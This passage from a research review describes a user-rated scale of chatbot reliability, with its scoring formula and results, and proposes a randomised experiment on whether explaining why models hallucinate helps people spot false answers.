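- logic
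- how easy false information is to recognise
- whether the chatbot responds to correction

The score for each topic is

score = (rating of positive statement − rating of negative statement) ÷ 4

Suppose a user agrees (+1) that a response was factually reliable and strongly disagrees (−2) that the model often made things up. The score for factual accuracy is then 0.75. The overall score is the average across the five topics. It runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the chatbot seems more reliable.

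To test the scale, 193 people each rated two of five chatbots. They asked questions whose answers they knew or could easily check, as well as trick questions, such as ones about people who don't exist. The ten ratings were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 (a standard measure of consistency on which 0.8 or more counts as good).

The average score was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for how easy false information was to recognise. In 43.8% of the ratings, people agreed that the chatbot had presented false information confidently and misleadingly. The questions were designed to provoke hallucinations, so scores in ordinary use would probably be higher.

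These ratings can't show how often the chatbots hallucinated, because the researchers didn't check the answers. Users can't report errors they miss, so a chatbot with very convincing falsehoods could score well. The scale alone also couldn't show whether a lesson on hallucination had worked. Scores might fall because people had become better at noticing errors or more suspicious of everything.

Müller and colleagues propose comparing the scores with independent fact-checks of at least 200 conversations. They predict a correlation of at least 0.40 and would rename or restructure the scale if the correlation were below 0.20.

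### An experiment on explaining causes

None of these trials isolates the effect of explaining why models hallucinate, because each either combined the explanation with warnings, advice or practice, or didn't measure judgment. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared explanatory, routine and sympathetic chatbot apologies, but it measured which ones people preferred, not whether explaining an error helped them catch the next one.

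A better experiment would randomly assign people to read one of three texts of equal length:

- an unrelated text
- a warning that chatbots make things up, with advice on checking answers and some neutral filler
- the same warning and advice, with an explanation of the causes in place of the filler

Everyone would then see the same chatbot answers, which the researchers had already checked, and could look things up before deciding whether to accept each one. Comparing the second and third groups would show what the explanation added. The researchers would mainly measure the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted, first on the same day and again some weeks later with new questions.

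The experiment would need to be much larger than Puppart and Aru's. If each person judged one wrong answer, it would need roughly 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40%. It would need fewer if each person judged several answers, but probably more if it had to show that people's judgment had improved and not just that their trust had fallen.

The wrong answers should include different kinds of error, because an explanation might help with some and not others. People who learn that models often get rare facts wrong might check an obscure birthday more carefully. They might also become less careful about famous people, and accept the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.
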